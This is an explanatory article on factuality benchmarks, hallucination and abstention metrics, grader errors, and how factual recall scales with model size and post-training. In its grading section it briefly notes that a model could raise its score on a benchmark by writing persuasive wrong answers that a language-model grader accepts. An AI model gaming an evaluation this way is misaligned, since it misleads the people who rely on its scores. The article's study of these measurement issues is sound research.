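A factuality benchmark measures how many questions with short, checkable answers a model gets right. Scoring requires only the model's answers, so outsiders can test any model they can query, including closed ones. Some benchmarks also count abstentions, where the model declines to answer or says it does not know, because people who rely on a model are usually better off with no answer than with a confident wrong one. The results can show whether larger models get more facts right, and whether they are better at distinguishing questions they can answer correctly from those they can't.

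### From answers to scores

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, released a benchmark of this kind in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. One question is which county contained the 79-acre farm in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then removed or rewrote any that were too easy or ambiguous. For example, it rewrote "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" as a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

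Models answer without web search or other tools. They are instructed to give only the answer and to be clear if they don't know, since that is better than a wrong answer. Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then grades each reply against a reference answer. For example, one question is about a fuel's heating value, and the reference answer is 24.8. The grader should mark "24.8" correct, "25" partially correct and "28.0" incorrect, and count "I'm not certain" as an abstention.

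Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining replies. The benchmark has three scores:

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the net score, runs from −100 to 100. A model scores 0 if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones or if it declines every question. In 2025, a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth among the 36 models tested.

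### Why the most accurate model can have a high hallucination rate

In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had both the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest index, 67, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and abstained or was partially correct on about 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get fully right, was therefore about 12 / (12 + 9), or 57%, though it could be anywhere from 51% to 63% because the published figures are rounded. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, had a rate of 8%.

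Fable's rate is high because the formula counts only the questions a model fails, and a model that fails few questions can still guess at most of those. If Fable learned the answers to five of the nine questions in every hundred that it now declines or answers only partially, it would know more and make no new mistakes, but its hallucination rate would rise to 12 / 16, or 75%. A very small model can get a low rate by declining almost everything.

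Gemini 4 Argon is a different case because it probably knows more than a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The three best index scores all belong to Fable at different settings, and the lowest of them is 64, so Argon's index is at most 64. Since Argon's hallucination rate is 4%, its accuracy can be at most about 66%. It therefore answers fewer questions correctly than Fable, but it gives wrong answers to at most about 4% of all questions, compared with Fable's 12%. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

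A person who has just received an answer would want to know what share of the model's answers are wrong, and none of the three scores measures that. For Fable, the share is about 12 / (79 + 12), or 13%. The next table gives the same figure for three models from 2025. The accuracies and hallucination rates come from Artificial Analysis, and the other columns are calculated from them. The last column leaves out partially correct answers.

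| Model (2025) | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Index | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 5 | 46% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model at the launch, less than a third of GPT-5's. It avoided many errors by answering fewer questions, but when it did answer, its answers were wrong slightly more often than GPT-5's.

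The highest index score rose from 4.8 at the launch to 33 in March 2026, when Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first. Fable's 67 is not directly comparable with either score because it comes from version 1.1, which dropped questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new version, so the change cannot explain the rise. There is also no sign that models have memorised the tenth of the questions that Artificial Analysis published. Across 86 models, scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

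### Accuracy, guessing and model size

Jackson and colleagues compared open models' scores with their parameter counts. Accuracy clearly rose with size, as one would expect if larger models can store more facts. But hallucination rates did not consistently fall with size, and size predicted the index poorly. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, with 9 billion parameters, had a better index than some larger models. The launch article for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, beat the larger Kimi K2 models because it guessed less.

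The December 2026 results still show no simple relationship between size and guessing. A model with 1.7 billion parameters has one of the three lowest hallucination rates, so a model doesn't need to be large to abstain. This does not show that larger models guess more, because the models also differ in post-training. The rates also cover different questions for different models. A large model answers many of the easier questions correctly, so its rate describes what it does with the harder ones.

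This comparison supports only part of the critics' worry. Larger models are more fluent and also know more, but they are not reliably better at recognising which facts they don't know.

### Why models guess

Researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that such answers arise because learning to predict text makes some errors unavoidable at first, and because developers then grade models in a way that discourages admissions of ignorance.

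The first part compares generating a statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a mixture of valid statements from the training text and an equal number of random false ones. A language model can sort them by the probability it gives each one. If *E* is the set of plausible false statements and |*E*| is their number, the model counts a statement as valid when its probability is above 1 / |*E*|. Kalai and colleagues prove that

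generation error ≥ 2 × sorting error − |*V*| / |*E*| − *δ*,

where *V* is the set of valid statements. The term *δ* measures calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it counts as valid and their actual share of the text. Training on text pushes *δ* towards zero, since a model with a large *δ* could predict better just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

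For example, if a person's birthday is missing from the training data and the model can't abstain, there is no basis for favoring any date, so each gets a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as false and gets half of the mixture wrong. The formula then gives a generation error of at least 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. This matches the actual error rate, since 364 of the 365 dates the model might name are wrong.

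Kalai and colleagues estimate how often models face such questions with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. It uses the share of things seen exactly once to estimate how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training on text. With 100 million training examples, the correction terms lower this bound by about two percentage points. Kalai and Vempala had proved a simpler version, without prompts or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

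The result holds for models of any size, because no pattern connects people with their birthdays. A larger model may memorize more of the birthdays in its training data, but it cannot infer the others. The result also holds when every statement in the training data is true, but it applies only to calibrated models before post-training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a database and a calculator could avoid all errors if it answered only the questions it could look up or compute and said "I don't know" to the rest.

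The theory fits some kinds of fact better than others. National capitals appear many times in training data, and models rarely get them wrong. Authors and journals also mention most publications repeatedly, but models often invent book and article references. Kalai and colleagues say this does not contradict their result, which gives only a minimum error rate, and suggest that neural networks may be poor at storing references. If they are right, how often a fact appears can't by itself predict whether a model will get it wrong.

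The second part of the explanation is that grading can reward guessing. If a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for saying "I don't know". They argue that developers choose data and training methods partly by these scores, and so end up with models that always behave as if they were taking an exam.

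Later experiments show that accuracy scores can hide differences in how often models guess. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave two OpenAI models 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. When the researchers told both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini had scored lower at first only because it abstained more often.

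The claim that grading makes hallucination persist has less direct support. Kalai and colleagues surveyed how benchmarks score answers, but they did not train matching models under different scoring rules and compare how often they hallucinated. The incentive probably matters, but GPT-5-mini and Gemini 4 Argon show that companies can build models that abstain often even while most benchmarks reward guessing.

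### How sure a model should be before it answers

Taking points off for wrong answers changes when it pays to guess. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model whose answer has probability *q* of being right can expect

*q* − *L*(1 − *q*)

points if it answers. This is more than 0 when *q* is greater than

*t* = *L* / (1 + *L*).

With no penalty, *t* is 0 and every guess is worth making. With a penalty of one point, as in AA-Omniscience, answering pays when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. (The 2025 version of the paper gives 2 as the penalty for 75%, a slip that the 2026 version corrects.)

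Because of this threshold, a high hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model estimates its own accuracy poorly. A model might have a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 questions and estimate that chance correctly. To get the best index, it should answer them all. On average it would get 60 right and 40 wrong, for an index of 20, but its hallucination rate would be 100% because it gave a wrong answer every time it wasn't right. A model that declined all 100 questions would have a hallucination rate of 0% and an index of 0.

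The index avoids this problem but assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. That might be reasonable for a quiz question, but not for a question about a lift's load limit. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can adjust to it. AA-Omniscience tells models that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, but not how much better. A model could reasonably interpret this to mean that it should decline whenever it is less than 90% sure, and it would lose points by doing so.

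Kalai and colleagues tried their proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the stated threshold rose, so they responded to the stakes at least in part. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four were so overconfident that they scored below zero, worse than if they had declined every question. The researchers also tested a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. For Gemini 3 Pro, with no penalty stated, this cut accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. But with one point deducted for each wrong answer, it would have raised the average score from 0.43 to 0.52.

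### Whether abstaining shows that a model knows its limits

A model may abstain because it recognises that it doesn't know the answer, or because something in the instructions makes it cautious. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated these two causes in 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the instructions stated a 75% confidence threshold, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line included, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points when the threshold was raised from 50% to 90%, although a higher threshold should have made the models more cautious.

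The models were therefore responding to the offer of a particular reply, but hardly at all to the stakes. With the extra line, abstention had little room to rise above 91%, but it did not rise without the line either. Moon also told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be right and asked whether to give it. Most models still almost entirely ignored the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, applied it to the stated probabilities, but hardly at all when they had to judge their own answers.

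The smaller models' estimates of whether they were right were still somewhat informative. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, adjusted the resulting probabilities using answers already marked right or wrong, and let a separate program decide which answers to give. At a threshold of 50%, this program answered 46% of the questions and was right on 71% of those. With the "I abstain" format, in which the models themselves chose when to answer, they answered 7% and were right on 82% of those. These results would score about 18 and 5 on AA-Omniscience's index. But when Moon made the adjustment on one set of questions and used it on another about less familiar subjects, the program did worse at a threshold of 75% than if it had declined every question, because the same probability no longer corresponded to the same chance of being right.

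Moon's test also compared OLMo 2 models of different sizes. With the 75% threshold and no extra line, the model with 7 billion parameters abstained on 6% of questions and scored below zero, while the one with 32 billion abstained on 36% and scored above zero. The larger model was better at avoiding wrong answers that lose points, partly because it probably knew more answers. But it was no better at following the threshold. When the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, its abstention rate fell from 40% to 37%.

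### Errors in the grading

All these scores depend on a grader that can tell right answers from wrong ones. A program that looks for the exact wording of the reference answer can miss a correct answer phrased differently. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that an answer that matches nothing on the list of reference answers may be a valid one the list leaves out, so a failed match does not by itself establish a hallucination. A language model used as the grader can recognise different wordings but also makes mistakes.

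Moon measured both kinds of error on 240 replies, using labels assigned without knowledge of which model wrote each reply. The main grader, a Qwen model, agreed with the labels on 97.1% of replies, and the strict program agreed with them on 83.8%. Many of the disagreements were about abstentions, because a reply can admit ignorance without using any of the phrases a program looks for. For one model in the study, the Qwen grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while the program counted 1%.

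The instructions for AA-Omniscience's grader are inconsistent. The grader must accept "100.2 million" when the reference answer is "100 million", but mark "28.1 million" only partially correct when the reference is 28. It must also accept 1.75 metres for a man whose height is 1.73, despite a rule that numbers must be correct to the last significant figure. Such cases may be rare, and Jackson and colleagues chose this grader because its grades matched those of human graders more closely than three other models' grades did.

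Small grading errors affect the hallucination rate more as models improve. If the grader had wrongly marked three of every hundred answers from Fable as incorrect, its true hallucination rate would be 9 / 18, or 50%, instead of 57%. The same three errors would hardly change the rate of a model that failed most of the questions.

Graders can also mistake a convincing answer for a correct one. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that language models used as graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics. A model could therefore improve its score on a benchmark that allows long answers by becoming more persuasive. AA-Omniscience limits this risk by asking for only the answer.

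### When the test supplies the facts

Most of AA-Omniscience's questions ask for names, dates, numbers or similar details, so high accuracy shows that a model remembers many of them. It doesn't show that the model can apply the field's concepts to a new case, and wrong answers about isolated facts are equally weak evidence that it can't. Someone who understood no law could memorise which county contained the farm in the Arkansas case, while a lawyer who understood contract law thoroughly might not know it.

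Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) designed *HalluWorld* so that models don't need to remember outside facts. They gave models descriptions of small artificial worlds, chess positions or records of work at a computer terminal, and asked what was true there. They count a claim as a hallucination if it is false in the supplied world. For the artificial worlds and chess, software works out the truth from the rules of the world or game. Fixed scoring rules, rather than a language model, grade all the answers. The terminal questions depend more on language models, because GPT-5.4 wrote them and judged whether they had clear answers.

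The artificial worlds are grids of squares with doors, objects, fire and floods. Some questions are about things the model can see. Others are causal and are about what will happen next, such as which squares a flood will leave passable. A third kind tests whether the model recognises that it lacks the information to answer, for example because it has not seen inside a room. The terminal questions include similar kinds, but the causal ones are mainly about what led to an event in the record. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

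| Model | Grid: visible facts | Grid: cause and effect | Grid: limits of evidence | Terminal: visible facts | Terminal: cause and effect | Terminal: limits of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.9 | 30.9 | 5.1 | 61.9 | 39.6 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 29.0 | 0.5 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 47.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 1.7 | 25.2 | 3.4 | 9.5 | 10.4 | 39.4 |
| GPT-5.5, thinking | 0.4 | 25.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 23.1 |

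The stronger models made far fewer mistakes about what was visible. But on cause and effect in the grids, GPT-5.5 was only slightly better than GPT-4o-mini, even though it could use about 16,000 tokens for thinking and GPT-4o-mini had 256 for its whole answer. Predicting cause and effect is closer to a test of understanding than recalling a date is, because the model has to apply rules to a new situation. The result gives the critics some support, since reading improved much more than prediction. However, these models differ in training as well as size, and prediction did not lag behind in the terminal results. Results also varied widely between grids. In one flooded room, Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors and OpenAI's o3 got 43% wrong.

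"Hallucination" covers more here than it does in AA-Omniscience. A model that miscalculates where the water will spread has made a reasoning error, not invented a fact to fill a gap in its knowledge. The questions about the limits of evidence come closer to testing for that kind of invention. GPT-5.5 almost never got these wrong in the grids, but it got 23% wrong in the terminal records, which run to tens of thousands of characters. Missing information is evidently much easier to notice in a small, tidy description than in a long, messy one. More thinking did not reliably help, since GPT-5.5 did best on these questions at the second-highest setting but did worse at most settings than with thinking switched off.

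## How recall of facts changes with model size and training data

In 2021, the largest language models were generally less truthful than smaller ones on questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 such questions for *TruthfulQA*, on subjects including health, law and politics, and tested GPT-3, GPT-2 and other models of the time on them. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people.

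Lin and colleagues attributed this to the way the models were trained. A model trained to imitate text from the web also imitates the web's mistakes, and a larger model imitates them better. They suggested that training models on something other than imitation would help more than making them larger. Developers now do this in post-training, so the result is weak evidence about current models. It also applied only to questions that have a popular wrong answer on the web. Later researchers have mostly asked about obscure facts, and larger models generally do better on those.

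### Training models on nothing but facts

When a commercial model gets a fact wrong, outsiders can rarely tell whether the fact was missing from its training data, the model failed to learn it, or the model learned a mistake. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, removed this uncertainty by training models from scratch on a Google database of facts. Each entry has a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, "track" and the name of a song. The researchers gave each model a subject and a relation, asked it for the object, and counted the answer as a hallucination if it matched no object the database listed for that pair.

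The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters. With the data held fixed, models hallucinated less if they were larger or trained for longer. None of them had post-training, so these results are the clearest evidence that size itself improves recall.

Developers usually train a model on each text once or a few times, but these models needed 20 or more passes to get close to their lowest hallucination rate. Even then, the largest model gave wrong answers about 5% of the time on the smallest dataset, although it had seen all of the roughly 6.5 million facts in it. Reaching 5% took a model about ten times larger than the usual guidance recommends for that amount of data.

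The long training that best helped the models memorize facts also made them worse at answering questions about facts held back from training. Every model hallucinated on these questions at least half the time, and the rate eventually rose with more passes through the training data. Some held-back facts can be inferred from others, but many, such as song titles, cannot.

For a model of a given size, training on more facts made recall worse. With ordinary text, more data usually helps. Hron and colleagues suggest that this is because ordinary text repeats facts, whereas their database stated each fact once. So "more training data" can mean more repetitions of a fact, which help a model recall it, or more facts to store in the same number of parameters, which make recall worse.

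### Whether the remaining errors are harder to detect

The same researchers trained networks, called detectors, to judge whether an answer is a hallucination. The best detectors started as copies of the model that gave the answer. They were more accurate on larger models' answers, but only because larger models made fewer errors. For example, if a model is wrong 5% of the time, a detector that never flags an answer is 95% accurate.

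Hron and colleagues used a score that combines the share of hallucinations a detector flags with the share of its flags that are correct. This score fell as the models grew, and they concluded that larger models' hallucinations are harder to detect.

But this score also depends on how common errors are. Suppose a detector flags 90% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If half of a model's answers are wrong, about 95% of the flagged answers are wrong. If only 5% of its answers are wrong, that figure drops to about 49%, even though the detector is just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper wrongly describes its score as independent of the hallucination rate, because even a detector that flags answers at random scores lower when errors are rarer. Its limitations section acknowledges that the imbalance between right and wrong answers had a strong effect.

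Some of the fall may still be real, if the errors that remain in larger models are harder to detect. To find out, researchers would need to test the detectors on equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each model. The experiment shows that when a detector flags an answer as wrong, the flag is more likely to be mistaken if the model is more accurate, but it doesn't show whether people also miss more of a larger model's errors.

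### A formula for recall

The models in that experiment were small and learned from artificial text. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked ordinary language models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from "health" to "school dropout prevention in rural areas".

SourceVerify, an automated service, searched scholarly catalogues for each reference and compared its title, authors, year, publisher or journal, and identifier with what it found. A matching detail raised the score, a contradicted one lowered it, and one that the service could not confirm added nothing. The researchers multiplied this score by a rating of the reference's relevance to get a quality between 0 and 1. Because the lead author co-founded SourceVerify, the other four authors checked 288 of the references without him. They found that the service had accepted none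 of the invented ones but had failed to confirm 17 real ones.

For 16 models from four families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the researchers fitted the formula

quality = *σ*(*α* log<sub>10</sub> *P* + *β* log<sub>10</sub> *S* + *γ*).

*P* is the number of parameters in billions (the unit that reproduces the study's scores). *S* is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly publications, and is a rough measure of the topic's coverage in the training data. The S-shaped function *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers estimated the other three symbols, which are constants, from the results. *α* = 1.48 sets how strongly quality depends on model size, *β* = 0.46 sets how strongly it depends on topic coverage, and *γ* = −5.19 shifts the whole curve.

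A tenfold increase in parameters adds 1.48 inside the brackets, which multiplies the odds, quality / (1 − quality), by e<sup>1.48</sup>, or about 4.4. A tenfold increase in coverage multiplies the odds by e<sup>0.46</sup>, or about 1.6. How much quality itself rises depends on its starting value.

| Starting quality | With ten times the parameters | With ten times the works on the topic |
|---|---|---|
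| 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

A topic would need more than 1,600 times as many works about it to match the gain from a tenfold increase in model size.

Smith and colleagues suggest that the curve has this shape because a model has to store more facts than it has separate dimensions for, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another. The model recalls a fact only when the signal for that fact is stronger than the interference. Frequent mention in the training data strengthens the signal, and more parameters weaken the interference. They say the data fit this explanation but don't prove it.

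The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation in quality across the 384 combinations of model and topic (*R*<sup>2</sup> = 0.599). Size alone accounts for 42%. Much of the rest comes from differences in how developers trained the models. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 0.32, while Qwen3's scored 0.05. The study can't show that coverage causes better recall, because the researchers could not see or vary the training data.

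The weakest models recalled almost nothing. Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters, gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were the same 1971 book with different years. Larger models recalled real works, including less famous ones. The median work that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Since the models chose which works to list, the scores measure what they recall best, and their recall of a typical paper is probably worse.

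Even a very large model does poorly on rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout, a topic with only 32 works in the catalogue. The researchers estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on that topic, although their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the sizes of the models used to fit the formula.

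### Facts take up room that skills do not

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models with 1,400 short questions on facts such as the founding years of universities and the research fields of little-known computer scientists. The questions covered seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy.

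Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. In these models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used per token, accounting for 67% of the variation compared with 41%. We would expect this if a model spreads its facts over all its parameters.

Li argues that facts like the year a university opened can't be compressed. If it could have opened in any of about 500 years, recording the right one takes log<sub>2</sub> 500, or about 9 bits of information, and no rule can supply them. By contrast, a model can store a procedure such as long division once and use it on any numbers. Better training should therefore let small models gain skills without increasing the number of facts they can hold.

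Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy on Li's questions rose by 0.13 points a month when size was held constant, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that depend more on reasoning, scores for models of a given size rose by about 2 points a month. A newer small model therefore tends to be better at reasoning than an older one of the same size, but no better at recalling obscure facts.

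Two features of the study could exaggerate this contrast. The GPQA scores came from the companies that made the models, and contamination may have raised some of them. Li also sorted the questions using six models of increasing capability, and dropped any question that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong. This removed ambiguous questions, but it also favoured questions on which accuracy rises with size. The selection cannot explain the whole result, because SimpleQA, a factual benchmark that Li did not design, shows almost the same pattern. Among the ten models with published SimpleQA scores, size accounted for 90% of the variation, and scores at a given size hardly rose over time.

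### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

A model can answer a question wrongly even when it has stored the relevant fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiProfile, a benchmark for distinguishing facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. It contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, one of which is that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

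To check whether a model has encoded a fact, the researchers give it the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, and have it either complete the sentence or answer a question about it, without thinking first. To check recall, they ask four questions without the passage. Two are direct, following the order of the source ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?"), and two are reversed ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?"). The model answers each question eight times and passes it if more than half the answers are right. The researchers count a fact as encoded if the model passes either task with the passage, and as known if it passes all four questions without it.

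The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without thinking, and 11 or 12% with thinking.

The definitions create some of this gap, because a model needs one success out of two with help but four out of four without it. A model that passed each of four independent questions 90% of the time would pass all four only 66% of the time. But some of the gap remains when the questions are scored separately. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reversed ones.

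In models designed for thinking, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, but it helped with only 5 to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Most of the benefit seems to come from recalling facts the models had already encoded. If thinking worked mainly by improving guesses, it would probably help more evenly across the two groups.

In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model. The share encoded but not recalled grew, reaching as much as 40% when the models answered without thinking. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scaling improves storage more than access. However, the second share grew partly because the smallest model encoded only 15% of the facts, which limited its share of encoded but unrecalled facts to at most 15%.

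Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from obscure ones, but it directly recalled 84.6% and 63.3% of them respectively. This also changes how one should read the formula for references, because a model that gives no correct reference on a rare topic may still have stored one. Wikipedia is a favourable case, though, because developers are likely to make sure it is in the training data, and they may not do the same for a little-read journal.

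### Asking the question backwards

Reversed questions are a small test of whether a model can use a fact or has only stored a sentence. Someone who understands that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk can reason from either the band or the club. A model that has only stored that sentence can recall the club when given the band, but not the band when given the club. Berglund and colleagues found that models often learn facts in only one direction, a failure they called the reversal curse.

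Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, and all but one recalled fewer facts when the question was reversed. But when the models were given four possible answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. The researchers infer that the models hold the association in both directions and only have trouble retrieving it.

This inference is doubtful. A model that sees "Oasis" among the options can retrieve where Oasis first played and check whether it was the Boardwalk, which requires only the association from Oasis to the Boardwalk. The multiple-choice result therefore fits a model that has stored the fact only in that direction just as well.

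Thinking before answering cut GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from 9 points to 2, possibly by letting the model propose bands and check each one. On a functional definition of understanding, a model that reliably does this can use the fact in both directions, however the fact is stored, although it often can't when it answers immediately.

The models did not depend on the exact wording of the source. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely followed Wikipedia's phrasing with more naturally worded ones and found no significant difference in any of 104 tests. A model that could only recite the passage should have done worse on the natural versions. People also find some facts easier to recall in one direction than the other, so failing reversed questions is not strong evidence that a model lacks understanding. Answering a reversed question correctly shows only that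 the model can use one isolated relation, which is much less than using the structure of a subject.

### Recognising a subject and getting its details right

A longer answer can be broadly correct but still get specific facts wrong. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models for short overviews of randomly chosen people, works and organisations. Each overview had to include three specified details, which for the actor Robin Williams were his occupation, birthplace and children.

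A program first compared each overview with a description of its subject to see whether the model had written about the right thing. If it had, the program checked the three details. The table shows the results for two versions of Llama 3.1, which are easier to compare than models from different companies.

| Llama 3.1 | Wrong subject, of overviews attempted | Wrong details, where the subject was right |
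|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 44% | 52% |
| 405 billion parameters | 11% | 27% |

The larger model was much better at recognising the subject, but its advantage on details was smaller. Averages for small open models and large commercial ones show the same pattern. About 40% of the large commercial models' overviews that passed the first check contained exactly one wrong detail.

Two things may make progress on details look slower than it was. First, the larger model recognises more obscure subjects, so the program checks it on harder details. Second, the program's first check agreed with human judgement 79% of the time, so differences of a few points in that column mean little.

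Li's results suggest that models recall details less well than names because texts include the details less often. Texts mention a famous bridge by name thousands of times, but few of them give the year it opened. For the most prominent subjects in that study, models identified the name 73% of the time and the year 47% of the time. A model can become familiar enough with a subject to write a fluent overview long before it has seen any one detail often enough to remember it.

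### Whether scaling is too slow to make models reliable

Some physicists argue that scaling can never make language models reliable enough for science. Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, start from the finding that a model's loss falls as a power of the resources used to train it:

*L* = *A* / *N*<sup>α</sup>.

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. *N* is the amount of data, parameters or computation, and *A* is a constant. A 2020 study by OpenAI found values between 0.05 and 0.095 for the exponent *α*, which is not the same as the *α* in the recall formula. Even if *α* were 0.1, slightly above that range, dividing the loss by ten would require multiplying *N* by 10<sup>10</sup>, and halving it would require multiplying *N* by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024.

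The arithmetic is right, but loss is not the same as error. Many sentences can continue in several good ways, so even a perfect model could not always predict the next word. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) traces this uncertainty to information missing from the input. If we allow for a minimum loss, the part above it shrinks much faster, with an exponent of about 1/3, so halving that part takes about 8 times the resources.

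In *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) reply that the floor makes up most of a large model's loss, so the total still falls very slowly. That is true, but the argument still fails because the floor represents choices that the text leaves open. A model that can't predict whether a writer will choose "sofa" or "couch" has not made a factual error. Coveney and Succi had already conceded that loss is only a "pseudo-metric" and that a lower loss does not always mean better answers.

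If errors fell with an exponent of 0.1, the larger version of Llama 3.1, which has about 51 times as many parameters as the smaller one, would make about a third fewer errors. In KGHaluBench, wrong subjects fell by three quarters and wrong details by almost half. Under the recall formula, errors also fall faster than that exponent implies for topics a model already handles well, where about three times as many parameters halve the remaining shortfall. For topics it barely knows, progress is almost as slow as the physicists fear. Raising recall from 0.10 to 0.33 takes ten times as many parameters and removes only a quarter of the shortfall.

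So the figure of 1,024 does not apply to factual errors, but making a model reliable on rare facts through size alone still takes a very large increase in size. Hron and colleagues needed an unusually large model to get errors down to 5% even on facts in its training data, and DeepSeek V4 Pro still does poorly on rural school dropout. Other methods can also reduce errors. In WikiProfile, thinking before answering cut the best models' recall failures by more than half, and a model that can search a database does not need to remember its contents. Coveney and Succi's argument does not cover models that think before answering, and they say loss is an even poorer guide for those models.

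### Separating size from post-training

Commercial models of different sizes usually also differ in post-training, which alone can change a factual score a lot. In the test of scholarly references, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored 0.64, and a version that another developer had trained further scored 0.70. Among models with 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 scored 0.61 and Llama 3.3 scored 0.45.

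Post-training has an especially strong effect on whether a model answers. In KGHaluBench, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion) both wrote about the right subject on 38.8% of questions. But Llama declined 31% of the questions and Gemma declined 3%. Gemma therefore wrote about the wrong subject almost twice as often, so comparing only hallucinations would make Llama seem to know far more.

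Li's scoring treats a refusal like a wrong answer, which can make a model appear smaller than it is. Claude Opus's score fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8. As a measure of size, that drop would mean the model had shrunk from about 1.3 trillion parameters to 236 billion, but Li attributes it to more frequent refusals. By the same measure, a version of Llama that Nvidia trained further appears seven times larger than its actual 70 billion parameters.

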